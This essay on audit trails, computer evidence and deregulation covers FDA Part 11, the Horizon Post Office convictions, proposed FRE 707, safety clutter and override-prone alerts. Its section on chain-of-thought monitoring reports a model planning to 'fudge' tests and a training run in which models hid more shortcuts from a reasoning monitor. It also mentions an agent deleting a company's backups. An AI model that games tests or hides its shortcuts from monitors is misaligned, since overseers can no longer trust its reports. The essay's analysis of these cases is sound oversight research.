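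Suppose a batch of tablets must contain at least 95% of the labelled dose, and the laboratory's instrument measures 93.8%. An analyst changes the settings that convert the raw signal into a result, reprocesses the same data and gets 95.2%. An audit trail lets an inspector see both results, the time of the change and the analyst's login, instead of only the passing result. The same applies if a company runs an AI program on clinical trial scans, dislikes the answer and runs a newer version.

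An audit trail helps expose misconduct only if someone reviews it. Able Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, recalled its whole product line in 2005 after FDA inspectors found that analysts had manipulated failing test results. The inspectors also found that quality staff had not been reviewing the audit trails. AI agents add another weakness, because Part 11 refers to "operator" actions. If an agent works under an employee's login, the trail will attribute the agent's changes to the employee.

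Companies complained that the FDA read Part 11 so broadly that it covered almost any computer used with a regulated document. In August 2003 the agency largely agreed. Its guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures — Scope and Application*, acknowledged that the broad reading could raise costs and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. The agency narrowed the scope to records that other FDA rules require and that the company keeps or relies on in electronic form. This excluded word processors that staff use only to type up paper documents.

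The FDA also generally stopped enforcing Part 11's requirements on validation, audit trails, copying and retention. Companies still had to follow the underlying rules on accurate and complete records, and the FDA still enforced the limits on who could use a system and the rules on electronic signatures. It recommended that companies decide whether they needed an audit trail by assessing the risk to product quality, safety and the integrity of the records, and said a trail matters most where users routinely change or delete records.

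The 2003 change was a sensible way to cut a rule, because companies still had to keep truthful records and the FDA mostly gave up a uniform way of proving that they did. But a company that decides for itself whether it needs an audit trail may decide wrongly, or choose whatever is convenient. Inspectors continued to find manipulated data, and in 2018 the FDA issued further guidance recommending that companies review changes to critical data before approving each record. Nobody has shown that the 2003 change made manipulation more common.

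### From unalterable storage to an audit trail

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep orders, account ledgers and business messages, mostly for three or six years. The SEC could reconstruct Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure, down to the 212 parent orders and the 97 unread emails, because records like these had survived. In 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firm had not kept the messages. The SEC found that the missing messages had deprived its investigators of evidence in several cases.

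From 1997, brokers who kept these records electronically had to use a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. That suited the optical disks of the time, but modern databases change constantly, so many brokers copied their records into a separate archive used only for compliance. In 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for not keeping records in the required format.

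In October 2022 the SEC decided to let brokers keep records in an ordinary system instead, if the system maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it, and the broker can recreate the original. If someone changes the record of an order from 500 shares to 5,000 after the trade goes wrong, both methods preserve the original number. The audit trail also shows when the change happened and which login made it, and the broker's staff work with the same system that investigators will examine.

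The alternative is a little weaker than storage that nobody can erase in one respect, because an audit trail is only as safe as the controls on the people and programs that could tamper with it. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's latest backups along with its database because its access token covered both. A broker whose AI agents have wide access should therefore keep the trail somewhere the agents' credentials can't be used. The SEC also requires the trail to identify the individual who made a change, "if applicable", so brokers have to work out for themselves how to identify a program.

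### Section 69 and the case for repealing it

In England and Wales, Parliament removed a rule about computer evidence without replacing it. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 applied to anyone who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence in a criminal trial. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate about restoring the section, they had to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output.

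The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in its 1997 report *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*. Its reasons had some merit, but they poorly matched what happened in the later Post Office cases.

| Law Commission's reason | How it fits Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system |
|---|---|
| Most computer errors are obvious at once or come from wrong data that someone typed in | Horizon's errors looked like ordinary shortfalls, and the Post Office blamed the people at the till |
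| Computers and networks had become too complex for anyone to certify | True, but complexity also made the faults harder for a defendant to find |
| The person relying on a printout may know nothing about the computer that produced it | The Post Office had a contract with Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, and could ask it for records; defendants could not |
| The section covered a printout used as evidence, but not one that an expert relied on to reach an opinion | This is as good a reason to extend the rule as to repeal it |

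The Commission expected an older common law principle to replace section 69. Courts presume that a mechanical instrument was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and if such evidence appears, the party relying on the instrument has to prove that it was. This seemed fair because a defendant only had to raise a real doubt. But the evidence for such a doubt is usually in the error logs of whoever runs the computer. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption has applied to computers in criminal trials since 2000.

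### What the repeal explains about Horizon

Horizon recorded transactions in Post Office branches. Many of the sub-postmasters who ran these branches were self-employed and had to cover any shortfall the system showed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's figures. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the number rose from about eight a year to more than 50 on average.

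The timing alone can't show that the repeal was responsible, because the Post Office was installing Horizon across the country at about the same time. There is also good evidence that section 69 did not prevent such mistakes while it was in force. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) includes a speech by Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, about a Northumberland postmistress who was prosecuted in 1998 and whose conviction had only just been overturned. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also contained errors. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March 2026 debate, Lord Beamish counted fewer than 30 Capture convictions, the first of which was then on its way to the Court of Appeal.

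Section 69 was weak partly because the courts made it easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working, since she was familiar with them, though not a computer expert. After the repeal, Fujitsu staff still signed statements, in almost the words of section 69, that the computer had operated properly at all material times. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, the High Court judge who exposed Horizon's faults, found that this passage was a company "party line". So if the section had stayed in force, the Post Office could probably have produced the certificates it needed.

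Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010, but her lawyers did not have the record of its faults. Her defence had a computer expert and repeatedly asked for more data. Weeks before the trial, Fujitsu had written a report on a fault that affected dozens of branches, but nobody gave it to her lawyers. The presumption did not decide the case, because the prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer to testify that the system was reliable. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

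In a 2025 press release, the Ministry of Justice also attributed the convictions to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, which kept sub-postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. But the legal presumption that the computer is right probably made the disaster worse, though it was not the main cause and nobody can measure its effect. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the figures in their cases, and a defence lawyer who knows of the presumption has one more reason to advise a guilty plea. The repeal also removed a routine occasion for prosecutors to ask whether the system had known faults.

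Records eventually exposed the failure. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing until the sub-postmasters sued. The log and other internal records helped Mr Justice Fraser conclude that for years Horizon had not been remotely robust. But in 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office had warned in writing that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes from meetings about Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

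### Reform in England by late 2026

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The government does not appear to have published a response. Ministers worry that a duty to prove every phone reliable would slow the courts for little gain, because nearly every criminal case now involves text messages or other digital material. The call for evidence therefore asked whether the law should distinguish such material from evidence that software generates.

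In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the amendment to give the government time to offer something better. By the March debate, the government was planning to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, objected that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could prove a glitch without access to the system that produced the evidence. The new rules do not seem to have arrived by June, since the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for that month contain no item on the subject, though these cover only one meeting. At that meeting the committee agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert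 evidence is admissible, and it would presumably be just as reluctant to abolish a common-law presumption.

Restoring section 69 word for word would be a poor remedy. In the *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, academics argued that both the section and the presumption are out of date, because police now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can work properly and still pick out the wrong person, so a certificate that the computer was working would not show that the match was correct.

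*Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), by Paul Marshall and colleagues, proposes a better rule. Anyone relying on a system's output would first disclose its log of known errors, its history of changes, and any audits. They would have to prove that the evidence was reliable only if these documents raised doubts. A well-run organisation already has most of them, so the duty would add little work, and it is useful to learn that an organisation can't produce them. Under such a rule, Misra's lawyers should have received the report on the fault before her trial. The rule would still depend on honest disclosure, but withholding a document it names is harder to excuse than failing to mention a doubt.

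The courts' own systems can have this problem too. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions reports in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

### America's proposed rule on AI evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on reliable methods. But the rule doesn't clearly cover a witness who only presses a button and reads out the result, such as a face-recognition match. In August 2025 the courts' rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Its original wording, given in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of basic scientific instruments.

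A few commenters thought the rule had no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action for the time being and redrafted the rule. The new version would cover only AI, require notice to the other side, and normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. A court could accept other proof, such as independent validation tests, in exceptional circumstances.

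Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect. In June the committee that oversees the drafters sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The drafters then planned to meet technical experts and practitioners on 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

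Narrowing the rule to AI removes some waste, such as requiring an expert to introduce the time on a parking receipt. But the narrower rule would probably miss a case like Horizon, because the redraft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and Horizon was an accounting program meant to add up transactions. A prosecutor could still present its false balance as an ordinary business record.

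### Whether written reasoning is a record

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If it reliably explained why a model acted, it would be a better record than any audit trail, which shows only what happened. Sometimes it does reveal the reason. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a model in training that had to make some code pass its tests. The model wrote that a genuine solution would be hard, that the tests checked only one function, and that it could "fudge" the result by making that function always return true. A second model reading the reasoning caught this.

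But the text doesn't have to match whatever produced the answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed, and training can widen the gap. Google described an example when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in a small training run, which was not part of any product, a penalty for gaming a task's scoring was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

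According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the run, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

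Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start and, assuming the 26% rise applies directly to shortcuts, 1,260 in an equal period at the end. The number mentioned in its reasoning would fall from 888 to about 801, while the number left out would rise from 112 to about 459. An investigator who relied on the reasoning would conclude that the model had improved slightly, when it had got worse. Google could see this because it also had the solutions to compare with the reasoning.

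This was one small run, and Google cites it as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding that penalty doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete, though. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for this didn't exist yet. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of earlier models. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that if growing capability alone explains the decline, this kind of monitoring is unlikely to last another year unless someone finds a way to improve it.

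A rule that accepted written reasoning as the official record would therefore be a mistake. Part 11 requires the audit trail to record an operator's actions independently, and a model's account of its own work is not independent. For an AI agent, separate software should log the prompt, the model's version, the documents it opened, the commands it issued and any human approval. The reasoning is worth keeping beside that log because it can suggest where an investigator should look. For example, an agent that recommends stopping someone's benefit may mention a payslip it never opened, and an investigator could check the log to find out.

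## Requirements that take time and protect nothing

When the FDA narrowed Part 11 in 2003, it accepted that a rule with a good purpose had come to cover computers where it protected nobody. Supporters of removal mandates think much federal regulation is like this. Several groups that answered OSTP's request made this argument in general terms, and researchers in construction, medicine and banking have measured particular requirements.

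### The case for removal

The fullest argument came from Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a research organisation funded partly by companies. They argue that because nobody knows yet what people will mostly use AI for, a rule written for AI now will probably forbid useful applications and miss harmful ones.

Old rules can have the same defect. American pilots must hold a medical certificate, which serves no purpose when software flies the plane. Federal brake standards require cars to have a foot control. An automated car doesn't need one but still has to brake, so only the form of that rule is out of date. Fruits and colleagues want agencies to specify results instead, such as staying in lane and avoiding obstacles.

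They also argue that a useless rule can keep small competitors out if complying costs the same whatever the firm's size. A $500,000 cost takes 25% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million a year and 0.025% of the revenue of one that earns $2 billion. Their main figure is an estimate that differing state privacy laws cost firms over $1 trillion in a decade, which is little evidence about the federal rules OSTP asked about.

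They also describe bans on generative AI at some federal agencies. Staff who can't use an approved tool may turn to their own phones and accounts, where the agency can't see what data they enter. Such a ban is worse than wasteful because it encourages the leaks it should prevent.

Finally, they argue that technology-neutral laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already cover most harms from AI, so agencies should enforce those laws, watch what goes wrong, and only then write narrow rules. They cite a 2004 law that barred the FAA from regulating passenger safety on commercial spacecraft until there had been enough flights to learn from, unless a serious incident occurred. But those passengers accept the risk in writing, which people whose scans or loan applications go through a program usually don't. Congress has also kept extending the ban, now to 2028, so after two decades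 the FAA still hasn't written the safety rules that were supposed to follow.

The economic idea behind this is option value, which Fruits and colleagues take from a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. If a decision is hard to undo and more information is coming, waiting has value. But Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of wild land, and they saw uncertainty as a reason to leave the land alone. The principle favours delaying whichever step is harder to reverse. That can be a new rule or the repeal of an old one, especially if the old rule produces the records that people would learn from.

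Americans for Prosperity made a shorter case against old rules in a letter that doesn't name a federal rule to repeal. The letter mostly concerns state laws, which the group wants to hold back with a temporary federal moratorium. It also reports that generative AI uses in federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, so the old rules may have slowed that growth but didn't stop it.

### Whether existing law is enough

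EPIC replied that the existing laws are the protection people have, and asked OSTP to withdraw its request. It also said that removing rules punishes companies that spent money to comply and rewards those that took shortcuts. This unfairness is real, but if it were reason enough to keep a rule, no useless rule could ever be removed. EPIC gave no measurements of what any particular rule prevents, so its letter is as little help as its opponents' letters in deciding which rules to keep.

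EPIC has the better argument on whether general law is enough. General law can replace specific rules only if agencies enforce it, and it often needs the specific rules to work. Fruits and colleagues count Regulation B's requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit as a barrier to AI. Refused applicants need those reasons to dispute false information or bring a discrimination case, though Fruits and colleagues object that the requirement doesn't directly advance equal approval rates for similarly qualified applicants. Short of repeal, they propose letting lenders give explanations that pass specified tests, even if nobody can fully interpret the model. That would be reasonable if the tests checked that the reasons were true.

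Their examples of enforcement are also out of date. They cite 2023 guidance on hiring software from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but link to an archived copy because the commission had removed it from its website. They cite the Justice Department's support for tenants who sued over a screening program with discriminatory effects, but in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority. They cite the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 campaign against deceptive AI products, but in December 2025 the commission set aside one of that campaign's orders, against a company whose tool could write fake customer reviews, and gave the AI Action Plan as a reason. The statutes all remain in force, but they are a weaker reason for dropping specific rules when agencies enforce them less.

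### Safety clutter

Workplace safety researchers had been studying useless requirements for years before OSTP asked about them. In 2018 Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety without making the work safer. They described three ways it builds up. Organisations duplicate a check, as when a crew sits through a half-hour talk with the client and then another with its own supervisor. They apply a rule too broadly, such as by making office staff follow the rules for field crews. Or they specify a simple practice in so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic burden.

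In *How To Reduce Safety Clutter*, an interview by Safety Labs by Slice, Rae explains why clutter persists. He once heard a company's general manager for safety complain about a routine risk check. The manager could have introduced the check on a whim, but needed the board's approval and evidence that it didn't work to abolish it. Accident investigators and auditors almost never recommend doing less. This is probably the best argument for a removal mandate, because without one few people have a reason to remove anything.

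Clutter can also displace real checks. Rae describes supervisors who leave the shop floor at midday and spend the afternoon on paperwork, so they aren't there to notice when someone does something dangerous. But he acknowledges that his team never ran a dedicated study of clutter. They pooled observations from long stays at many workplaces and then asked practitioners whether the conclusions seemed right. He thinks the evidence is weakest on the harm clutter does.

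*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes the activities that organisations carry out to manage safety from the prevention of injury. These activities may help prevent injury, but they also have other purposes, such as showing outsiders that the organisation takes safety seriously.

*Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, June 2026) draws on three seven-hour discussions with 29 experienced construction safety practitioners and about 200 hours that one researcher spent with crews on 11 building sites. It concludes that clutter is usually a wasteful part of an activity, not the whole activity. Most of the types it identifies are "conditional", meaning that a useful activity becomes clutter because it is excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard to access. Only "pure" clutter has little value however well people do it. AIHS's *Construction safety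 clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) gives the example of using a site's overall injury rate to judge its risk of serious injuries, which the evidence doesn't support.

The study shows what practitioners regard as useless. It did not measure injuries, and Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed to link clutter directly to serious injuries. The Australian university RMIT's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* warns that removing clutter without evidence about the consequences is risky.

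Rae also suspects that rules that specify results, the remedy that Fruits and colleagues prefer, have caused rapid growth in documents written mainly for auditors. Such rules are supposed to reduce bureaucracy by letting a company choose its own methods, but the company then has to prove to outsiders that those methods work.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software allows better measurement because it records every warning and what the prescriber did next. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers at one Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

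The prescribed drug was the one on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of these alerts, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug at some point, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues concluded that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

| Had the patient received the drug before? | Alerts | Overridden | Accepted |
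|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 71,357 | 70,639 | 718 |
| No record of it | 30,135 | 29,779 | 356 |

But prescribers accepted about 1% of alerts in both groups. Suppressing every alert in the first row would also remove two-thirds of the alerts that changed a prescription (718 of 1,074). Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, since a patient who has tolerated a drug can usually take it again. Before switching the alerts off, the hospital could have someone read those 718 records.

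A high override rate doesn't prove that an alert is waste. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Where reviewers checked the overrides, they judged 63.4% to 100% appropriate for allergy alerts, but only 27% to 87.5% for alerts about patients' kidney function. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers sampled 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

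Alerts often waste time because they are set to trigger too easily. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital, of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, which comes to about 25 corrections per 1,000 overrides reviewed. One pair of blood-thinning drugs caused half the alerts. The software raised false alarms partly because it looked for interacting drugs over too long a period. Shortening that period would remove many false alarms and keep the check.

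The format of alerts matters too. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes an older comparison of two hospitals. Prescribers accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital that didn't. But the first hospital apparently blocked the most dangerous drug combinations outright, so its 100% may be due more to the block than to clearer warnings.

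Useless alerts do harm by wearing out attention, an effect doctors call alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, such as a prompt about a vaccine, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit, would accept fewer in total if given five, because the acceptance rate would fall to 9.8%, or 0.49 per visit.

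The study compared clinicians with each other, so something else about those who get many reminders may explain part of the effect. Clinicians who got more repeat reminders for the same patient within a year accepted fewer reminders, while seeing more patients and the time since a reminder's introduction made no difference. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, so removing them looks like an easy way to save attention. The 711 warning lines that a Citigroup trader dismissed in one pop-up are an extreme case of the same problem.

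This doesn't make alerts as a whole wasteful. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials. But ten of the 13 didn't report whether patients did better, and researchers stopped one trial early because of unintended consequences.

Asking users which alerts they dislike is a useful start, but their answers can mislead. In the hospital survey in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, doctors ranked as most problematic an alert telling them that it was too late in the day for a pharmacist to check the prescription, even though it warned them that a safeguard was missing. The hospital removed two other kinds of alert that it judged not critical to safety. Administrators have their own bias. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision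 Support* found that they considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, whereas clinicians wanted it to change a patient's care.

### Alerts about money laundering

American banks must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. Their software flags patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just under the $10,000 threshold for automatic reports, and staff investigate. Columbia SIPA's *Detecting Financial Crimes* puts the false-positive rate at 90% to 95% and adds that banks miss chances to investigate the most valuable alerts, but it doesn't explain how the rate was measured. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, gives firmer numbers. Nineteen institutions told the institute they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports,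 so 96% of alerts led to no report. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. That follow-up figure is probably too low, because the banks wanted lighter rules and don't always hear what investigators do with a report.

Whether a low alert threshold wastes a bank's time depends on how many useful reports the extra alerts produce. Suppose a bank flags anyone who deposits more than $5,000 in cash a week. That produces 10,000 alerts a year, each taking half an hour to check, and 500 are worth reporting. If the bank raised the threshold to $8,000, it would get 4,000 alerts and 480 of them would be worth reporting, which is about four hours of work per report. The 6,000 alerts between the two thresholds would take 3,000 hours and yield only 20 more reports, or 150 hours each. A bank can estimate these numbers by investigating a sample of customers below its current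 threshold.

The requirement is clearly not all waste. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States after leaving about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, while three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The penalty in that case also explains why banks set their thresholds low, since missing a criminal can cost them far more than checking thousands of innocent customers. The OCC withdrew its 2021 statement on managing the risks of models used against money laundering when it replaced SR 11-7, but the law still requires banks to have their anti-money-laundering programmes independently tested.

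### Yearly checks of simple models

The 2011 guidance on bank models called it good practice to validate every model fully "at some fixed interval". According to an October 2025 OCC bulletin, people came to read this as every year. The guidance did ask for a yearly review, but that could be much lighter than a full validation. Small, simple banks therefore paid for a full validation annually, and some set up their own modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed. The OCC said that its guidance doesn't require this of banks with up to $30 billion in assets, and promised not to criticise them solely for how often or how thoroughly they validate, if their choices are reasonable. This is the regulator's account, and the OCC didn't say how many banks were affected or what they spent.

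The waste here is in requiring validation every year. If a fault can appear at any time, a yearly validation will find it after six months on average, and one every three years will find it after 18 months. The longer gap matters little if the bank also compares the model's forecasts with actual losses every quarter, because a large error will show up there first. Validating less often was therefore sensible as long as the quarterly comparison continued. The April 2026 guidance is harder to defend because it also dropped that comparison for most small banks. The yearly rule was never written down, so a short clarification was enough to remove it.

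### What delay costs

A worthwhile review can still do harm by taking too long. Folic acid, a B vitamin, prevents many neural tube defects, severe malformations of the brain and spine, if women get enough of it around conception. Since 1998 the FDA has required it in enriched flour, and these defects have become about a third less common. But the rule didn't cover corn masa flour, a staple for many Hispanic families, whose babies have a higher rate of the defects. In 2012 a flour manufacturer and several health charities asked the FDA for permission to add folic acid to corn masa flour. The agency agreed in April 2016, after four years that included a study of whether the vitamin would break down in the flour.

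Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had modelled how much more folic acid women would eat and how far that would lower their risk. They estimated that about 40 cases a year would be prevented, with a range from 0 to 120. At that rate, the four-year delay led to 160 preventable cases. But that assumes manufacturers would have added the vitamin as soon as they could. In 2018, two years after approval, researchers checking shops in Atlanta found it in two of 20 corn masa flours and none of 41 corn tortilla products. If only a tenth of the flour had contained it, the delay would have led to about 16 cases. Estimates of the harm from delay often leave out this adjustment for uptake.

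Delay can do much more harm when a product spreads quickly. Under a 1992 law, the FDA charged drug companies fees, hired more reviewers and worked to deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper bound, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years. The law shortened the wait mainly by paying for more reviewers and left the required trials in place, so the waste was the time applications spent in a queue, not the review itself.

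Fruits and colleagues' main example of delay is weaker. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018, the road safety agency took 15 months just to ask for public comments, and the company withdrew its request in 2020. The agency handled the review poorly, but GM needed the exemption because the car had no steering wheel or pedals, and it could test the same software in cars that had them. Nobody had shown that removing the wheel and pedals would save lives, so the delay did not hold up any proven benefit.

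Fruits and colleagues credit a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins with reducing deaths by 20%, and blame Medicare's payment rules for slowing the spread of such tools. The study behind that figure compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose clinicians took longer. It did not compare hospitals with and without the software. Some of the difference may come from faster clinicians or from cases that were easier to recognise, so delaying the tool could cause far fewer deaths than the 20% figure suggests.

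## Tests for telling protection from waste

Because a hospital had logged every drug allergy alert and what the doctor did next, researchers could show that many of the alerts waste doctors' time. Few rules leave records like that. A reviewer carrying out a removal mandate usually gets detailed figures from companies on what a rule costs, but has to work out alone what it prevents. Several sets of published criteria help with choosing which rules to examine, but an agency could follow any of them and still remove a protection by accident.

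### What the published criteria miss

American presidents since Jimmy Carter have periodically told agencies to review their old rules. In *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2014), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gave eleven factors for deciding which rules to review first. They include new technology, public complaints, the combined burden of related rules, differences from other countries' rules and poor compliance. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), which covers how often to repeat such reviews, adds requests for waivers to these factors.

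Many of these factors measure how much a rule bothers the people who must follow it. That is useful to know, but firms may ask for waivers either because a rule is pointless or because it stops them from doing something profitable and dangerous. ACUS did include a rule's likely net benefits, and an agency that estimated those honestly would have to count the harm the rule prevents. But ACUS told agencies to ask mainly whether a rule achieves its intended purpose, and incidental protection is never the intended purpose. ACUS came closest to addressing such protection in 2021, when it mentioned "ancillary impacts", meaning effects secondary to the statute's aim.

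ACUS's most useful suggestion is that agencies with enough staff should consider giving the review to officials who neither wrote nor enforce the rule. Bank regulators wanted independent validators for the same reason. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that repealing a rule should require the same economic test as adopting one. That standard is stricter than the ten-for-one order, whose targets ignore the benefits of rules.

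A sludge audit starts with the burdens an institution imposes, such as forms and waiting times. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, recommended that institutions regularly review these burdens, choose the least burdensome way to reach each goal, and check that the benefits justify the costs. Where the numbers aren't available, he would accept a rough judgment of whether the burden is proportionate. He thinks burdens can prevent rash decisions and fraud, protect privacy, or gather useful data, although Sunstein (2024) thinks most defences of sludge are weaker in practice than in principle. None of these reasons covers protecting third parties from faulty products.

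Sunstein's own example shows the difficulty. PreCheck, an American programme, gives enrolled travellers a quicker airport search. He assumes that 5 million members each use it four times a year and save 20 minutes each time. He puts the total at 400 million hours, worth at least $1 billion. The correct total is 400 million minutes, worth about $180 million at his rate of $27 an hour. More importantly, he counts the time saved and the cost of running the programme but not any weapons that the quicker search misses. PreCheck may still be worthwhile with those counted, since members go through a background check first, but the time saved isn't enough to show that.

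Other researchers have tried to make these audits more exact. Atzori's *Measuring Administrative Friction* (2025) finds existing definitions and methods vague and hard to apply, and proposes measuring sludge through transaction costs, the costs of dealing with an organisation. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* draws good-practice principles from ten case studies of government audits. This work should improve estimates of the burden a rule imposes, which reviewers already know better than the protection it provides.

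Bozeman originally counted a rule as red tape if it imposed a burden and did nothing for its purpose. Other scholars objected that this forces a choice between useful and useless, and Bozeman later accepted that a rule can be defective in some parts and sound in others (Pérez 2022, *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration*). In 2012 he proposed defining a rule as red tape if it contributes less to people's objectives than they spend on complying with it. This definition is close to what a reviewer needs, but most researchers have measured red tape by asking managers how much of it they face, and the answers change with the wording of the question. A manager at a software company can describe the paperwork well but usually cannot know which patients the forms protected.

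### Chesterton's fence

People who defend old rules often cite the English essayist G. K. Chesterton. In a passage from his 1929 book *The Thing*, reproduced in *Chesterton's fence*, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses and tells him, "Go away and think." The first reformer may be allowed to destroy the fence only after he has found out what it is for.

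Requiring people to explain why a rule exists before they remove it suits a reviewer in a hurry, because it puts the work on the person who wants the change. An article on Econlib, an economics website, objects that critics of regulation often do know why a rule exists. Many of them draw on public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, and conclude that lobbyists got most regulation passed to protect their own firms at the public's expense. That is sometimes true, but a rule can catch faults even if established firms wanted it to keep out competitors, and a well-intended rule may catch none.

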